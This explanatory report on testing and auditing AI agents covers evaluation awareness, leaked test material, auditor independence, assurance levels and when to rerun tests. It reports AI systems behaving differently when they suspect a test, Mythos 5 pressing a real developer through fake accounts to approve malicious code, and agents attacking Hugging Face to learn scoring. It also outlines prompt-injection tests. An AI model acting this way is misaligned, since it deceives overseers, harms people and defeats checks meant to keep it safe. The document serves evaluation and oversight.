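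According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96 percent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Testers therefore can't assume that the model believed this test was real work. But the figure doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested, or that the suspicion changed its behavior. It also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, since it might raise the same question just as often in ordinary jobs.

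A cautious tester could discard every run in which the model suspected it was being tested. If the invoice agent completed 3,000 trials without a failure but suspected a test in 96 percent of them, only 120 would remain. From those 120, the tester could rule out failure rates above about 2.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent from all 3,000. The remaining trials may also be unrepresentative, because the cases that look most like ordinary work may be the ones that least tempt the model to misbehave.

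Anthropic measures something closer to an effect on behavior. Investigators examine a model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test is connected to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports such a connection in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

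A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better, or it might take more risks because it believes nobody can get hurt. The second possibility appeared in AISI's hacking exercise in July 2026, when Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

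Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that everything was simulated. The model might make the same assumption in real use and be wrong. A pass is weaker evidence, though, if the model suspected a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, but disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains it.

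The best remedy is to measure evaluation invariance, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. The company could mix a few forged invoices into each day's real ones, have the payment system intercept any payment the agent makes on them, and compare the results with those from the sandbox. If the agent paid 1 percent of forgeries in the sandbox and 4 percent in live work, the company should rely on the 4 percent figure. Reliably detecting a difference that size would take more than 400 forgeries in each setting.

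Some tests remain valid even when a model suspects it is being tested, because their results don't depend on its good behavior. The payment system rejects a forbidden command whatever the model believes, and a stop switch that doesn't need the model's cooperation will work on a suspicious model too. A drill in which clerks pay invoices by hand doesn't use the model at all. The more a model suspects tests, the more a company should rely on controls it can test in these ways.

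### Optimizing for known tests

A developer that knows the tests can improve its results without making its system safer. Carmakers know Euro NCAP's tests too, but several of its rules limit how much they can gain from this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparable rules for outside audits of the leading AI developers. Auditors would choose their own methods and pass criteria, and work in an environment where the developer can't watch or influence the tests.

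| Euro NCAP's protection | Closest equivalent for AI | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It selects the cars | Auditors confirm that the model they tested is the one in use | The developer also runs riskier models that auditors never see |
| Independent laboratories run the crashes | Auditors use an environment closed to the developer | The developer decides whether to grant access |
| A car needs a good result in every area | Each hazard has its own minimum result | Developers neglect hazards that have no minimum |
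| It makes the tests harder over time | Testers write new cases for each release | Results from different years become hard to compare |

Brundage and colleagues call the problem in the first row "portfolio blindness." A developer may run preview versions, customized models for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than its public product. An accurate audit of the public product can therefore still give the wrong impression of the developer as a whole.

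Testers can estimate how much preparation has inflated a score by writing new cases of the same kind. Suppose the invoice agent catches 99 percent of 300 forgeries in a battery its developers have used for months, but only 92 percent of 300 new ones. That seven-point gap is very unlikely to be luck, because its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 1.7 percentage points. The new forgeries might be harder, so testers should also give both sets to a system that has seen neither. If that system does equally well on both, preparation is the likelier explanation, and the company should use the 92 percent figure.

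### Leaked test material

Developers can optimize a model for a test by accident. Test questions may reach the model's training data through a public website, a supplier's logs or an engineer who uses failed cases as examples. The system being tested can also seek out information about the test, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their exercise was scored. UK AISI monitors for cheating during evaluations and treats the number of attempts it detects as a minimum.

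Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding canary data to help testers detect a broken promise. A canary might be a random string of 30 characters placed in every test file. If a later model can complete the string from its first half, it has almost certainly trained on a test file. A model that can't complete the string may still have trained on the questions, because somebody may have copied them without the string, or the model may have learned from a file without memorizing the string.

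Anthropic and AISI have also tried a technical safeguard, software called PySyft, which uses protected areas of a computer chip so that the tester can't see the model's workings and the developer can't see the questions. Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

The manufacturing company can protect its own tests more simply. If it has 900 unrelated forgeries, it can give 300 to its engineers, use 300 to decide on release, and lock away the other 300. Once engineers have changed the agent to fix particular failures in the second set, that set is no longer a fair test, and the company needs the third. It should also check whether its model supplier keeps or trains on what customers send, since every test passes through the supplier's computers.

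### Who does the testing

A developer that tests its own model wants it to pass, and an outside tester may too if the developer pays it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims about AI still depend on tests by the company or by vendors it selects. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, whose auditors failed to stop its accounting fraud, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their money from a few large clients. Rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. AI auditors would find it hard to stay within those limits, because an auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get nearly 17 percent of its income from each.

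Independent testers may still need a developer's money or access to its models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of AI and ran on credits that OpenAI paid for. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving the model to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The decision caused concern inside the British government, according to a Financial Times account cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

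Independence from developers also isn't enough if one body both sets a standard and judges whether it has been met, as the NSA does under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside experts can catch errors. It would bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, while federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centers don't depend on money from developers, because their agreements restrict outside work. But they already work under Defense Department contracts, and the NSA is part of that department, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of AI companies.

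Outside audits are about to become more common in the United States. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. But there is no deadline for finishing the audits, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

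Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord also doesn't define who may conduct an audit or what makes an auditor independent. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then approve them. Desai's company sells accredited audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave both points undefined. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

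California has taken a slower route. It passed a law, SB 813, under which it is to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

### How much an audit can establish

"Independently audited" could describe three weeks of questions sent to a chatbot or years of access to a developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. A higher level means that auditors take less on trust, not that the system is safer. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

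The levels depend heavily on the auditor's access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal workings, and gray-box access lies in between.

| Level | Access and time | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of a model, its written reasoning and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in safeguards | Hidden abilities, other systems, anything the developer conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
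| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access, full safety documents, samples of logs and staff interviews, for months | Carelessness, selective reporting, policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the samples, skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything, for years | Most concealment, major training runs that the developer didn't disclose | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
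| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and records by several teams, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

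When Brundage and colleagues surveyed audit practice in December 2025, it had barely reached AAL-1, the first level. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and most assessments covered a single point in time. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models was among the first to qualify as AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but were uncertain about both. Since the accord sets no standard for the audits, a company could meet its December deadline by commissioning an AAL-1 review.

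That would leave evaluation awareness mostly unexamined. An AAL-1 auditor can read a model's written reasoning but can't look for suspicion that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's 43 percent figure came from examining the model's internal activity, so an outsider would need at least AAL-2 access to check it.

The proposal covers developers of frontier models, so it wouldn't assess the manufacturing company. It would still help the company, because an audit of the invoice agent can be fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model it runs on. The company could ask its supplier for that audit's level and scope, and for a list of what the auditors didn't examine.

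### Which changes should trigger new tests

Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If one of these conditions changes, the certificate would be downgraded until someone reviews the change. They also propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. An auditor might review a developer's management once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor settings continuously.

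There is no agreement on how large a change must be before it requires a new certificate. For a company with one agent, the practical approach is to ask which earlier results a change has made doubtful.

| Change | What the old results no longer establish | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Anything that depends on the model's judgment | The full battery |
| New instructions or settings | How the model tends to behave | Every test of the model's behavior |
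| New tool or permission | The worst thing the system can do | Assign the risk class again, then test the new access together with the old |
| New group of users | That the inputs and rules of authority still fit | Robustness and access-control tests based on the new users' requests |
| Incident or near miss | That the battery covers this hazard | A reproduction of the incident, then every test of the control that failed |
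| New kind of attack | That the system resists attackers | Tests with hostile inputs |

The last row requires new tests even though the company has not changed the system. If the model's supplier changes it without notice, the weekly test invoices used to catch silent errors can reveal the change, provided it is large enough. The company should also investigate any sudden shift in ordinary records, such as twice as many handoffs to the manager.

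### Partial and full reruns

A full rerun is the safer choice when the model itself has changed, because an update meant to improve one behavior can alter another, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. It is also the right choice when the system moves into a higher class or nobody can say exactly what changed.

A partial rerun makes sense when ordinary software limits the effects of the change. If the company lowers the agent's payment limit from $10,000 to $8,000 and the payment system enforces it, testers can check the new limit and the handoff to the manager. They have little reason to repeat the tests on blurred scans.

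Testers can use the safety case to choose which tests to repeat after a change, because it links each test result to the claims it supports. They can mark every claim that relied on the changed part and repeat the tests behind those claims. They should also repeat a random sample of the tests that the change shouldn't affect. If any of these now fails, the company has misunderstood the change and needs a full rerun. A sample of 300 tests would reveal most large faults, but even if all 300 pass, the failure rate could have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

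The choice between a partial and a full rerun also depends on cost. Suppose a partial rerun costs $2,000, a full one costs $20,000, and a fault that only the full one would find would cost the company $400,000. The full rerun is worth the extra $18,000 if the chance of such a fault is above 4.5 percent (18,000 ÷ 400,000). The company will have to guess that chance, but the calculation shows how low it must be to justify the partial rerun.

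Small risks also accumulate. If each of ten successive partial reruns has a 2 percent chance of leaving a hidden fault, the chance that at least one does is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The company should therefore set a date for a full rerun even if every change has been minor.

### How one permission can change the class

Suppose a sales manager asks for permission to have the document assistant, which is Moderate under Stanford's scheme, email summaries to customers.

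Permission to email customers moves the assistant from Moderate to High in Stanford's tiers, even though the model and the files stay the same. The High tier covers irreversible actions, and nobody can take back an email that a customer has read. The company had left hidden instructions out of the assistant's test battery partly because the assistant couldn't send anything out, and that reason no longer holds.

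The company could instead let the assistant email only colleagues and have the mail server block every other address. The assistant could then stay Moderate if testers confirm that the block works.

| | Email to anyone (High) | Email to colleagues only (Moderate) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Repeat a sample, since the instructions now describe an email tool | The same |
| Hidden instructions | Plant 300 unrelated instructions to send out a marked document. **Pass:** it never leaves. | Plant instructions to send files to colleagues who may not read them. **Pass:** none arrives. |
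| Access control | Have employees ask the assistant to email files they may not open. **Pass:** it sends none. | The same, and send messages to outside addresses directly from its account. **Pass:** the server rejects all of them. |
| Offline operation | Cut the connection while it sends a message. **Pass:** at most one copy arrives, and the user learns whether it did. | The same |
| Rollback | Hold messages for ten minutes. **Pass:** staff can cancel a bad batch within that time. | Restore the version without email. **Pass:** it can no longer send anything. |

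With the narrower permission, the company no longer has to answer the hardest question, which is whether the model will ever leak a document to an outsider. It tests a fixed rule on a mail server instead. The sales manager would have to forward each summary, which takes a few seconds and gives somebody a chance to read it first. If customers need hundreds of summaries a day, the company may decide that the High battery is worth its cost.

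### A gate before release or monitoring after it

People disagree about how much should depend on testing the most capable models before release. Some, including the think tank Third Way and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, want to require developers to meet a set standard before they can release a model. Amodei has drawn a comparison with aviation.

A gate is most valuable where harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and fixing a model later does not help the victims of a weapon it helped build. A legal requirement would also apply to every developer, whereas under voluntary testing, as Brundage and colleagues note, careful developers bear costs that careless ones avoid.

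The United States did not require drugs to be approved before sale until after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation industry leaders themselves championed a 1926 law that made some certification compulsory, because they believed airplanes could not succeed commercially without federal safety rules. Mandatory safety checks can therefore help an industry by giving customers a reason to trust it.

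Others, including a May 2026 commentary in Fortune, emphasize what happens after release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts that testing before release is necessary but argues that it "cannot be the center of gravity for control". It favors releasing a model in stages, collecting live data, handling incidents, and requiring developers to renew their permission to operate. Part of its case is that in about 29 percent of transcripts, Mythos privately considered whether it was being tested. Records of real use also cover tasks and users that no tester thought of.

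Monitoring finds many failures only after they have done harm. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update was in use for about four days, and Anthropic took months to discover that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January. Monitoring protects people only if somebody notices a problem in time and can stop the system.

Critics of drug-style approval also argue that frontier AI doesn't fit its assumptions. Regulators approve a drug as a fixed substance for stated conditions, after trials on patients like those who will take it. But developers revise a frontier model every few months, and its users set it tasks that no trial included. Supporters of approval can answer that it need not cover everything a model does. A regulator could test only for the few abilities that might cause irreversible harm, and leave the companies that deploy the model to check everything else, such as whether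 an invoice agent pays the right supplier.

A mandate can also require poor tests. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a law that listed particular tests could soon be out of date. Lawmakers could let a technical body revise the list, as Euro NCAP revises its protocols. Aviation offers a model but also a warning, since Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly on regulators who let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

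How much to rely on each method depends on how quickly a failure would be noticed and whether it could be reversed. If the invoice agent files an invoice under the wrong department, a monthly review can catch the mistake and a clerk can correct it. If it sends $9,000 to a thief, the review comes too late, so the company needs evidence before it lets the agent pay anyone.

Renewable permission combines the two. The company could authorize the agent for 90 days at a time, with a low payment limit at first. To renew the permission or raise the limit, the agent's managers would have to show both its error record in live work and a pass on tests it had not seen before. A serious incident would end the permission early.
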